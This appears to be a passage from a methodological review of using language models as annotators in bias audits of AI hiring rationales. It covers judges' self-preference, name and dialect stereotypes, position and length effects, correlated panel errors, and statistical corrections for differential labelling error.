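The judges here read AI rationales, as an annotator in a bias audit does, but they scored quality instead of assigning labels. A model that favors its own prose can easily add half a point for clarity, but it has less room to label the prose as mentioning a safety certificate when it doesn't. Tags that imply criticism, such as "endorses a stereotype", leave more room for leniency than factual ones, although the overall result in *BiAxisBias* barely changed when no model judged its own rationales. Leniency would probably do the most harm when an audit compares several models and uses one of them as the annotator.

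### Why findings on self-preference conflict

Later studies separated self-preference from quality and strictness more carefully, but reached different conclusions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models favoured their own medical answers even when they couldn't see who wrote them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no such preference overall after removing differences of style. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favoured other models from their own family, such as Qwen or Llama.

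| | Ansari and colleagues | Chae and colleagues | Awuni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Answers to 620 clinicians' questions | Sets of 20 story elements chosen from a shared list | Answers to 194 general prompts |
| Judges | 8 models | 10 models | 4 model families |
| Each model's own wording visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judges assess their own work | Yes | Yes | No, only their family's |
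| Type of judgment | Ranking of eight answers | Score from 1 to 7 | Choice between two answers |
| Result with authors hidden | Own answer placed 1.22 positions higher | No overall self-preference after controls | 3.4 to 8.4 points more support for own family |

In the medical study, each judge ranked eight answers to the same question in random order. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank an answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven judges. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author put it third, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 positions (GPT-5.6 Sol).

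Hiding the authors' names did not reduce this preference. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, the bias was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

The same study shows why the negative figures for GPT-5.1 and Claude in the merchant study are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked those answers 2.22 positions higher than they did. Terra evidently gave low scores to all models, and even lower scores to its rivals than to itself. Comparing only raw scores, as the merchant study did, would have suggested that Terra was biased against its own answers.

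Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to shared style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer. Judges may also favor answers that match their own medical conclusions. A model that recommends one drug as the best treatment will then reward answers that recommend it too. The planned review by physicians, which could show which rankings were better, is incomplete. This kind of agreement should matter less for tagging, which doesn't depend on whether the stated reasons are right.

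Chae and colleagues removed each model's wording from the comparison by having ten models repeatedly choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then scored one another's choices for qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Much of this gap reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6, for example, had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything one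 of two adjacent scores, and including them raises it to 0.18. A further analysis of all ten judges allowed self-preference to differ between them. It found no significant average effect but wide variation, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

Awuni and colleagues had judges choose between answers from different model families, and show that differences in quality can easily be mistaken for bias. The better way to measure a judge's bias towards its own family is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points in both cases. The more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, makes Qwen look strongly biased (16.0 points) and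 Yi unbiased (−0.4), because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. That text was about twice as predictable to them, measured by the probability they assigned to each word or word fragment. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the more predictable text might also be better in ways the judge detects. The results also cover only models from 2024.

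Familiarity could explain the results of all three studies. Models favour their own prose when they can read it, even if its author isn't named, and the overall preference disappears when every model uses the same sentences. Chae and colleagues argue against this explanation because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But their experiment is a weak test, because a judge can find the choice of story elements familiar without finding the wording familiar. The studies also differ in their tasks, models and measures, and only an experiment that varied the wording alone could settle the question.

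None of these studies tested tagging. Familiar wording could plausibly affect an ambiguous tag, for instance by making an annotator more likely to read "a different perspective" as innocent. Choosing an annotator from outside the audited model's family is an easy precaution, but choosing a stronger one may not help. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on pairs of answers of about equal quality and found that more capable models were not reliably less biased. Having judges compare one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A codebook of separate yes-or-no questions works in a similar way, but the study did not test this approach on tags.

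### Stated authors

Telling a judge model who made a selection can change the score it gives. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally. They then told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when described as the judge's own than when described as another model's. Who had actually made it had no significant effect. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work described as their own and lowered them for work described as another model's.

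When the same judges scored research proposals on a ten-point scale, describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. An auditor therefore can't assume that telling a judge who wrote a text shifts every category in the same direction.

These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where showing names slightly weakened self-preference. One difference is that Chae and colleagues told the judge which work was its own, whereas the medical prompt gave only model names. A judge that doesn't connect a name with itself wouldn't be expected to treat the work under that name as its own.

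Descriptions of a text's human author can also affect a model's judgments. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models judged texts labelled with the author's age, education, ethnicity and gender. Across all types of label, verdicts shifted by an average of about 18% for explanatory answers and 23% for creative writing. The largest shift was 74%, in one Qwen model's verdicts when the author was labelled as educated. Age labels had strong effects that the judges' explanations almost never mentioned, so asking an annotator to justify its annotations is a poor way to find out whether it reacted to the author's description. Gender labels had no consistent effect.

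*Faithful or Fabricated?* reports that cues such as false source labels and meaningless badges shifted judges' explanations as well as their verdicts. Both became more stable when the judge had to write down its evidence before scoring anything and could not change that evidence afterwards. An annotator could similarly copy out the relevant snippet before choosing a tag. But the simplest protection is to remove the audited model's name from the prompt, the file name and the rationale, because the annotator doesn't need it to choose a tag.

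### The wording of the prompt and the order of options

An annotator's prompt can suggest which label to give. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) used a judge model to label which of two job candidates a model's reply favoured. The judge's prompt, given in the appendix, described Candidate A as coming from a historically privileged group and Candidate B from a marginalised one, and said they were otherwise identical. The paper acknowledges that this could prime the judge to interpret outcomes in demographic terms, but argues that it doesn't change which candidate the reply favours.

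That defence is reasonable for extraction, where the answer is usually plain in the text. It would be much weaker for a tag that records whether group membership was a reason, because an annotator told that two candidates differ only in ethnicity has a strong hint about how to interpret an ambiguous remark.

The order of options can also affect a judge's verdict. In the comparisons by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed the winner 55.4% of the time. Randomness alone can't explain so many reversals. If a judge picked a given answer with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so it must often have chosen by position.

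Newer and stronger judges are less affected by the order of the answers they compare, but the bias remains. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts of a very small Qwen3 model and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge.

Even when an annotator labels one rationale at a time, the order in which the categories are listed could affect its choice. In a similar task, described in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), language models judged which of two named people an AI-written response supported, with "neither" as the third option. A separate model labelled 25% of the responses as supporting the first person and 25% as supporting the second. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first person for 15.1% of responses and the second for 29.7%, while GPT-5.4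 chose them almost equally. Llama may have preferred the second option, but the study didn't swap the options to test this. An auditor can test for such a preference by relabelling a sample with the categories in a different order.

### Fluent, long and misspelled text

Judges often react to how a text is written when they should be assessing its content. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve kinds of bias and found severe effects in most of the judges, including strong ones. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in the scores a judge gives to texts that differ only in surface features, such as tone or apparent confidence.

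Length has an especially large effect. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 positions higher on average, after adjustment for the judge and the answering model. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so this difference may not all be error. Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of length better by adding the same harmless filler to answers. Their measure of bias towards the padded text was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

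Annotator models can also mistake fluent writing for good reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites work by Wu and Aji in which models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising their form. In its own experiments, wordy or confident presentation could change a judge's verdict and explanation even when the underlying summaries were identical.

A model that answers accurately alone can make mistakes after reading another model's argument. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave models factual questions with a false hint that most people had chosen a certain answer. Kimi K2.5 answered 87.5% correctly by itself, but only 40.0% after reading the reasoning and answer of Qwen2.5-72B, which had seen the same hint. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in the same role, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

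The risk that writing style will affect an annotator model's labels is greatest when the codebook asks for an assessment, such as whether a reason is job-related or well supported. A polished rationale might then get a better label than a clumsy one with the same content. The risk is lower when the codebook asks whether the text cites a certificate. Length needs separate attention even when every label is correct, because a longer rationale has more room to mention any given factor.

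Poorly written text can cause a different error, in which a judge labels a neutral response as favouring one person. Ryu and colleagues added typos to about 30% of the words in each response and had the judges label the responses again. Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 labels from "neither" to one of the two people and only 2 in the other direction. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were 30 and 24, a difference that chance could explain. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole text to recognise a neutral response, but can choose a person from a single legible fragment.

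The researchers call the new labels "fabricated" bias, but they didn't check whether the chosen person was the one the stereotype would target. Their result shows that weak annotators can mistake a neutral text for one that takes a side. The labels were for AI-written text, so the result is closer to tagging than the quality scores are. AI rationales seldom contain typos, but they may quote an applicant's own writing or an interview transcript. Adding particles from Singaporean, Indian or West African English changed the weak judges' labels about as often as adding internet slang did.

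### The annotator's own associations with groups

An annotator model can also label the same words differently depending on whom they describe. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, which comes from a labelling task rather than from quality scores. Nineteen models gave about four million answers to 39 yes-or-no questions about short biographical texts, such as whether the person was self-disciplined or a good communicator. The texts came in pairs that differed only in a first name associated with a particular ethnic group.

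The gaps were mostly small but often pointed the same way in nearly every model:

| Name compared with a White-associated name | Label | Average gap in "yes" answers (points) | Models in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 of 19 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 of 19 |
| Asian | Sociable | −4.0 | 18 of 19 |
| Black | Hireable | +3.1 | 19 of 19 |
| Arab | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 of 19 |

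Only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, so the evidence for most individual gaps is weak. The agreement between models is stronger evidence, although the 19 models aren't independent confirmations because they were trained on similar data.

Hireability stands out because the models favoured minority names. Törnberg suggests that developers trained models to avoid the most familiar form of hiring discrimination and overcorrected, while leaving other stereotypes in place. An auditor who tested an annotator only on hireability might conclude that it favours minority groups and miss its tendency to describe people with typically Black names as less disciplined.

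Dialect had far larger effects. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with the same content. The models labelled the dialect version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often and its writer hireable 31 points less often. They also labelled that version angry 15 points more often. Whether the gap in professional tone is an error depends on the codebook, since some employers would define a professional tone as standard English. The gaps in hireability and anger are harder to defend because the content was the same.

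The experiment with names is the better guide to an audit of AI rationales. A hiring model normally writes about applicants in standard English, so the annotator sees their names but not their dialect unless the rationale quotes them. The questions asked what a person was like, which leaves more room for stereotypes than most tags do, such as whether a rationale cites someone's self-discipline. The risk of stereotyping is highest in borderline cases such as Maria Jensen's "collaborative style", which an annotator might count as personality for a woman and as a management skill for a man.

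That example is hypothetical, and the evidence on gender is thin. Törnberg always compared names of the same gender. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares models' labels with those of different groups of human annotators. When not told to adopt a point of view, every instruction-tuned model tested matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and graduates better than people with less education. The gaps between male and female annotators were below 0.01. These results concern whose judgments the models resemble, not how they label texts about men and women.

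Human reference labels may not reveal an annotator model's systematic errors, because people can make the same errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on human labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. People were less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

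Törnberg warns that comparing a few labels with human ones is unlikely to reveal these effects. If about half the texts get a "yes", random samples of 50 per group will often differ by ten points through chance, enough to hide a six-point gap. A more sensitive test is to apply Karjus's suggested relabelling check to the names and pronouns in finished rationales. This test needs no human labels, because swapping the names and pronouns should leave the labels unchanged wherever gender isn't part of the argument.

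### When a panel helps

Suppose a panel of three annotators labels a yes-or-no category by majority vote, and each annotator is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in two situations:

- All three err: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.
- Exactly two err: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases.

Suppose three annotator models each mislabel 10% of rationales on a yes-or-no question, and the auditor takes the majority label. If the models' errors are independent, the majority label is wrong for 2.8% of rationales. If all three always err on the same rationales, the error rate stays at 10%, and the auditor has paid for two extra sets of labels without reducing it.

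Real panels fall between these extremes. Yang and colleagues formed panels by sampling the same model several times and asking it to choose the better of two answers. They then measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. A formula that included the correlation predicted the panels' accuracy to within two percentage points.

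Applying that formula to the three annotators above shows how quickly the benefit disappears:

| Correlation between errors | Error rate of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.39 | 8.1% |
| 0.70 | 9.6% |
| 0.95 | 10.0% |

Using different models helps, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. The correlation of 0.39 in the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is closer to tagging than to scoring. Their answers were compared with the majority label from 100 people for each item.

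Kohli converts the average correlation, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, no number of additional models could raise the figure above about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But an auditor can identify the best model only by checking the models against reference labels. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel was a better choice than a model picked at random.

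When all nine models gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, such labels would almost certainly have been right. On the items that every model got wrong, about half the mistakes came from overusing "contradiction". A panel of annotators could likewise all read "cites gender" too broadly, and adding votes wouldn't correct that. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that Kohli estimates the panels lost to correlated errors.

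A panel is most useful against errors peculiar to one annotator, such as a preference for its own family's prose or for the second option in a list. The choice of members matters, as Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel and one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. A panel offers little protection against associations that all its members share. All 19 of Törnberg's models rated the dialect texts as less professional, so any panel drawn from them would have done the same.

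## How labelling errors become a false finding of bias

Labelling errors can produce a false finding of bias when their rate differs between the groups being compared, which is called *differential error*. If the annotator model wrongly tags 5% of the rationales about men and 10% of those about women, the auditor may report a difference in the audited model's reasons that doesn't exist. If it wrongly tags 5% of the rationales about each group, both counts rise, but the comparison between them stays mostly accurate.

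### From the true rate to the observed rate

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that an annotator labels positive, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it labels negative. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often rationales cite a candidate's personality. The annotator tags some rationales correctly (sensitivity × true rate) and some by mistake, because it also tags a share of those that don't cite personality. Adding the two gives the formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses for models that judge AI answers:

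observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the annotator has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, subtracting one group's observed rate from the other's leaves:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

If the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for both groups, the observed gap is 0.85 times the true gap. True rates of 20% and 30% become observed rates of 22% and 30.5%, so a gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.5. Error rates that are equal across groups can't create a gap where none exists, and they can't reverse one unless the annotator does worse than chance. They can hide a gap, though, because a smaller difference is harder to tell from noise.

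Labelling errors distort ratios more than differences when the label is rare. If 2% of the rationales about men and 4% of those about women cite personality, the same annotator would report 6.7% and 8.4%. A reason the model gives twice as often for women would seem only about a quarter more common.

An annotator can be equally accurate for men and women and still produce a false difference between them. Suppose the true rate is 20% for both groups. If the annotator has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 for men, it labels 90% of their rationales correctly. If it detects only half of the true cases for women but produces no false positives, it also labels 90% of their rationales correctly. The measured rates would then be 26% for men and 10% for women.

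### A false gap from an accurate annotator

Suppose an audit has 1,000 rationales about men and 1,000 about women, and 200 in each group cite personality. The annotator finds 90% of these in each group, but its specificity is 0.95 for men and 0.90 for women, perhaps because it more often reads a remark like "collaborative style" as personality when the candidate is a woman.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
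| True cases tagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Non-cases tagged by mistake | 40 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Observed rate | 22% | 26% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |

The annotator is 92% accurate overall, which most validation reports would present as a success. Yet the audit shows a four-point gap, which is statistically significant at the 5% level (z ≈ 2.1, treating the rationales as independent). If the annotator's two specificities were swapped, the gap would be equally significant in the other direction.

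Real samples would vary around these expected counts. An audit of this size would find a significant gap about 55% of the time, although the test is supposed to give a false positive only 5% of the time. Labelling more rationales makes this worse, and with 5,000 per group, the auditor would find the false gap almost every time.

The same annotator can also hide or reverse a real difference. In each row below, its sensitivity is 0.90 for both groups.

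| True rate, men / women | Specificity, men / women | Observed rate, men / women | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 0.95 / 0.90 | 22.0% / 26.0% | Created |
| 20% / 20% | 0.90 / 0.95 | 26.0% / 22.0% | Created in the other direction |
| 25% / 20% | 0.95 / 0.90 | 26.3% / 26.0% | Hidden |
| 22% / 20% | 0.95 / 0.90 | 23.7% / 26.0% | Reversed |

Differences in specificity matter more than differences in sensitivity here because most rationales don't contain the reason being labelled. At a true rate of 20%, a five-point difference in specificity between groups creates a false gap of four points, while a five-point difference in sensitivity creates a gap of one. False positives matter even more for rare labels, such as open appeals to gender.

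A more accurate annotator can distort a study's result more than a less accurate one. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which annotators recorded adverse events and the drug's true effect was 1.0. Labels from an annotator who made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but one missed events mainly in the treatment group, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in the control group, which gave 1.43.

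Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for economists who use a model's labels as the outcome in a regression. The bias in each coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables. With two groups, the bias is the difference in their average errors. In the example, false alarms and misses together raise the count by 20 per 1,000 for men and 60 per 1,000 for women, which creates the false gap of four percentage points.

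Camuffo and colleagues warn that even an annotator with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. For two groups of equal size, the bias is greatest when every error falls in one group and in the same direction, which at 95% accuracy would create a false gap of ten percentage points. That is larger than the gaps many audits look for. The unverbalized biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in models' decisions, for example, averaged 3.4 points. An annotator would have to be right 99.5% of the time to guarantee, from accuracy alone, that a false gap is no larger than one point.

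### Why errors might differ between groups

The group cue itself can affect an annotator's labels, as it did in Törnberg's experiment with first names. Differential error can also arise without this effect, because the audited model may write about the groups in different words, and some wording is much harder to label. In *The signal is the ceiling*, models read baseball fans' comments and predicted the ratings the fans had given from 0 to 10. The three better configurations came within one point of the rating 83% to 86% of the time on clearly positive comments, but only 42% to 44% of the time on comments about problems such as queues or parking. The difference between kinds of text was more than twenty times the difference between those configurations on any one kind.

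Fans wrote these comments, and the ratings partly depended on things the comments left out, so the figures don't estimate errors in labelling AI rationales. They show how strongly errors can depend on wording. If an audited model's rationales mention "ten years of experience" for men and "a steady presence" for women, the women's rationales contain more phrases that could count as either qualifications or personality. An annotator that ignored pronouns would still make more mistakes on the women's rationales.

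Auditors need to check each dataset for differences in error rates between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared models' labels with those of individual people from different demographic groups. Error rates were fairly even across the groups in all three datasets, and none of the 21 statistical tests found a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In the dataset with the largest gap, a model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. These are groups of people who labelled the texts, not people described in them, so the study doesn't show whether errors would be as even across rationales about different groups of candidates.

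Karjus recommends checking an annotator's performance separately for each group being compared. This is sensible, but a small check can easily miss a difference that matters. Suppose people label 200 rationales per group in the example, about 160 of which are non-cases. The difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.90 would be statistically significant in only about 40% of such checks. In the other 60%, the auditor might conclude that the error rates were equal and report the false gap.

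### Hiding the group from the annotator

Auditors can mask the cues before labelling by replacing names with "the candidate" and "she" or "he" with "they". This can remove only the errors that the cues cause, not those that come from different wording, and it may leave other clues in place, such as a women's college, parental leave or military service.

An auditor can tell which source of error is responsible by labelling three versions of each rationale: the original, one with the names and pronouns of the other sex, and a masked one. If the cues caused all the extra false alarms in the example, giving the 1,000 women's rationales male names and pronouns would reduce the total number of false alarms among them from 80 to 40. If the wording caused them, the total would stay at about 80.

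Suppose the swap removes 70 tags and adds 30, which allows for some random changes in both directions. McNemar's test on the 100 changed labels would give a z of 4. The swap can't show which version of a label is correct. If it makes little difference and the gap between men and women remains, either the audited model gives men and women different reasons or the model's wording affects the annotator's errors. Only labels from a source other than the annotator can distinguish these two explanations.

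Masking works for labels such as "cites a certificate", whose meaning doesn't depend on who the candidate is. When the label concerns the candidate's group, masking either fails or removes the evidence for the label. For example, a model might say that Maria Jensen would bring a "different perspective" to an all-male team. If the auditor removes only her name and pronouns, a reader can still guess that the candidate is a woman. If the auditor also removes "all-male", the reader can no longer guess this, but also can't recognise the remark as an appeal to gender.

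The loss is likely to differ between women and men. Suppose 20% of the rationales about women and 5% of those about men cite the candidate's sex as a reason, and half of the women's cases but none of the men's are indirect remarks like the one about Jensen. An annotator that misses all the indirect remarks once they are masked, but is otherwise perfect, would report 10% for women and 5% for men. Masking would therefore introduce a differential error and reduce the measured gap from 15 percentage points to 5.

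Replacing references to a group with neutral codes preserves more of the meaning. If "the client will only deal with a man" becomes "the client will only deal with a member of group X", the annotator can still see that group membership was a reason, though not which group. But someone has to find all such references first, and deciding whether "a different perspective" is one of them is the judgment the annotator was supposed to make. A practical compromise is to label each rationale twice, using the masked text for questions about qualifications or personality and the original for questions about the group.

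For the masked questions, the auditor can instead keep the gender cues, have the annotator label each rationale once with male and once with female names and pronouns, and average the two labels. Any tendency to see personality in women then affects both groups' rationales equally, so it can shrink a gap between the groups but not create one.

### Correcting the rates with known errors

If the auditor knows the annotator's sensitivity and specificity, it is possible to calculate the true rate from the observed one. Rogan and Gladen worked this out for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives their estimator:

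true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives the right answer for both groups:

- Men: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%
- Women: (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.80 = 20%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for results based on AI judges. For comparisons between groups, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it within each group, using that group's own error rates. Using overall rates is safe only if the groups' error rates are equal. In the example, applying the overall specificity of 0.925 to both groups gives corrected figures of 17.6% for men and 22.4% for women. The false gap is then 4.8 points, which is larger than the gap before correction.

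A related shortcut is to measure the annotator's errors on one audited model's rationales and reuse the figures for other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the annotator's error rates to be the same for every model. That is a strong assumption for rationales, because a model's rationales are harder to label if it writes vaguely.

The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Even with a good test, it can be very imprecise if the error rates come from a small sample. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who were tested for HIV, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. Correcting for the sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 found in another study lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But that specificity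 came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

An auditor who looks for rare appeals to gender faces the same problem. If the annotator tags 3% of rationales and has an estimated specificity of 0.95, the formula gives a negative rate. At that specificity, the annotator would have tagged 5% by mistake even if no rationale cited gender, so the estimate must be wrong for these rationales or the low count partly due to chance.

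### Correcting the gap with a sample of human labels

Auditors rarely know error rates in advance, but they can have people label a random sample of the rationales and use it to correct the comparison directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe one such method, which they call *prediction-powered inference*, in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For each group:

1. The annotator model labels all the rationales, and the auditor calculates the share it tags.
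2. People label a random sample, and the annotator labels the same sample.
3. The auditor subtracts the human rate in the sample from the annotator's rate in the sample. The result estimates the annotator's average error.
4. The auditor subtracts that error from the share in step 1.

Suppose people correctly label a further 200 rationales about men and 200 about women. On average, the annotator's rate in these samples will be 2 points too high for men and 6 points too high for women. Subtracting these errors from 22% and 26% leaves an expected rate of 20% for both.

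The method makes no assumption about how the annotator errs. Its margin of error depends on two sources of chance: which rationales people happened to label, and which ones the annotator happened to label. For each group, Angelopoulos and colleagues add the two variances:

variance = (variance of the annotator's errors) / (number of human-labelled rationales) + (variance of the annotator's labels) / (number of other rationales)

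An error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. For men, false alarms make up 4% of all labels and misses 2%, so the variance of the errors is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. For women, with 8% and 2%, it is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variances of the labels are 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716 and 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The variance of the gap is therefore:

0.0596/200 + 0.0964/200 + 0.1716/1000 + 0.1924/1000 ≈ 0.00114

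The square root is 0.034, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.6 points. If the auditor used only the 400 human labels, the margin would be 7.8 points. The 2,000 machine labels therefore add about as much precision as 80 more human labels per group.

A refinement called PPI++ makes better use of the same data. In the form given by *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, it takes the difference between the annotator's rates in the large set and in the human-labelled sample, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the result to the human rate. A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. Here the best weights are about 0.66 for men and 0.55 for women, because the annotator's labels are informative but too noisy to get full weight.

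| Method in the example | Expected gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's labels, uncorrected | 4 points | ±3.7 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±7.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the human sample | 0 | ±7.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±6.6 |
| PPI++ | 0 | ±5.5 |

The uncorrected labels have the narrowest margin because that margin ignores the annotator's errors. Rogan–Gladen does no better than the human labels alone because it uses the human sample only to estimate error rates, and not as direct evidence of the rates being measured. If the auditor already knew the error rates exactly, the Rogan–Gladen margin would be 4.5 points, which explains the appeal of reusing old error rates.

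None of the corrected margins is small enough to detect a real gap of four points reliably. Validation samples of about 100 texts, common in the studies of AI rationales, would be far too small, because with 50 human labels per group, prediction-powered inference would have a margin of nearly 12 points. To reduce the margin to four points, the auditor could have the annotator label 10,000 rationales per group and people label about 410 per group. Without the annotator, people would have to label about 770 per group.

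### Samples that favour doubtful cases

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning. This method works with the kind of sample that Karjus describes for rare labels, in which people read more of the rationales that seem likely to have the label, but every rationale has a known chance of selection.

The method first trains a simple statistical model on the human-labelled texts to predict the human label from the annotator's label and other features. It then gives each text a corrected value:

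- If no person labelled the text, the value is the prediction.
- If a person did, the value is the prediction plus (human label − prediction) / (chance of selection).

In the example, the annotator tags 260 of the women's rationales as citing personality and 180 of them do, so the prediction for a tagged rationale is about 0.69. If people check one in six, the value for a checked rationale becomes 0.69 + 0.31 × 6, or about 2.5, when they confirm the tag, and 0.69 − 0.69 × 6, or about −3.5, when they reject it. Neither number makes sense as a label for one rationale, but each checked rationale stands in for six, and across many rationales the corrections cancel the prediction's errors. The auditor can then use the corrected values in a regression that also accounts for the job or the audited model.

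The chance of selection can vary between rationales. An auditor might have people read half of the rationales the annotator tagged and a tenth of the rest, then multiply the corrections by 2 and 10 respectively. If people read only tagged rationales, the auditor could not detect the cases the annotator missed.

Egami and colleagues ran a simulation in which 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common each category was in 17 sets of human-written text, using an older model, Flan-UL2, and 100 human labels per dataset. On misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, but its estimate was off by 9 points and its intervals almost never contained the true rate. The correction removed the error and gave somewhat more precise estimates than the human labels alone. A less accurate annotator reduces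 this gain in precision but does not make the corrected estimate wrong. On toxicity, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the correction still removed the error, but the result was barely more precise than the human labels alone.

### Whether an auditor can do without human labels

Ludwig and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to use a model's labels in this way needs a sample labelled by humans. The researcher must first say what procedure would produce trustworthy labels given unlimited time and money, such as careful reading by an expert. Knowing that a model usually comes close to those labels doesn't help, because its remaining errors may follow any pattern, including one that differs between the groups the researcher is comparing. Uncorrected model labels are safe to use for every possible question only if they match the expert's labels exactly.

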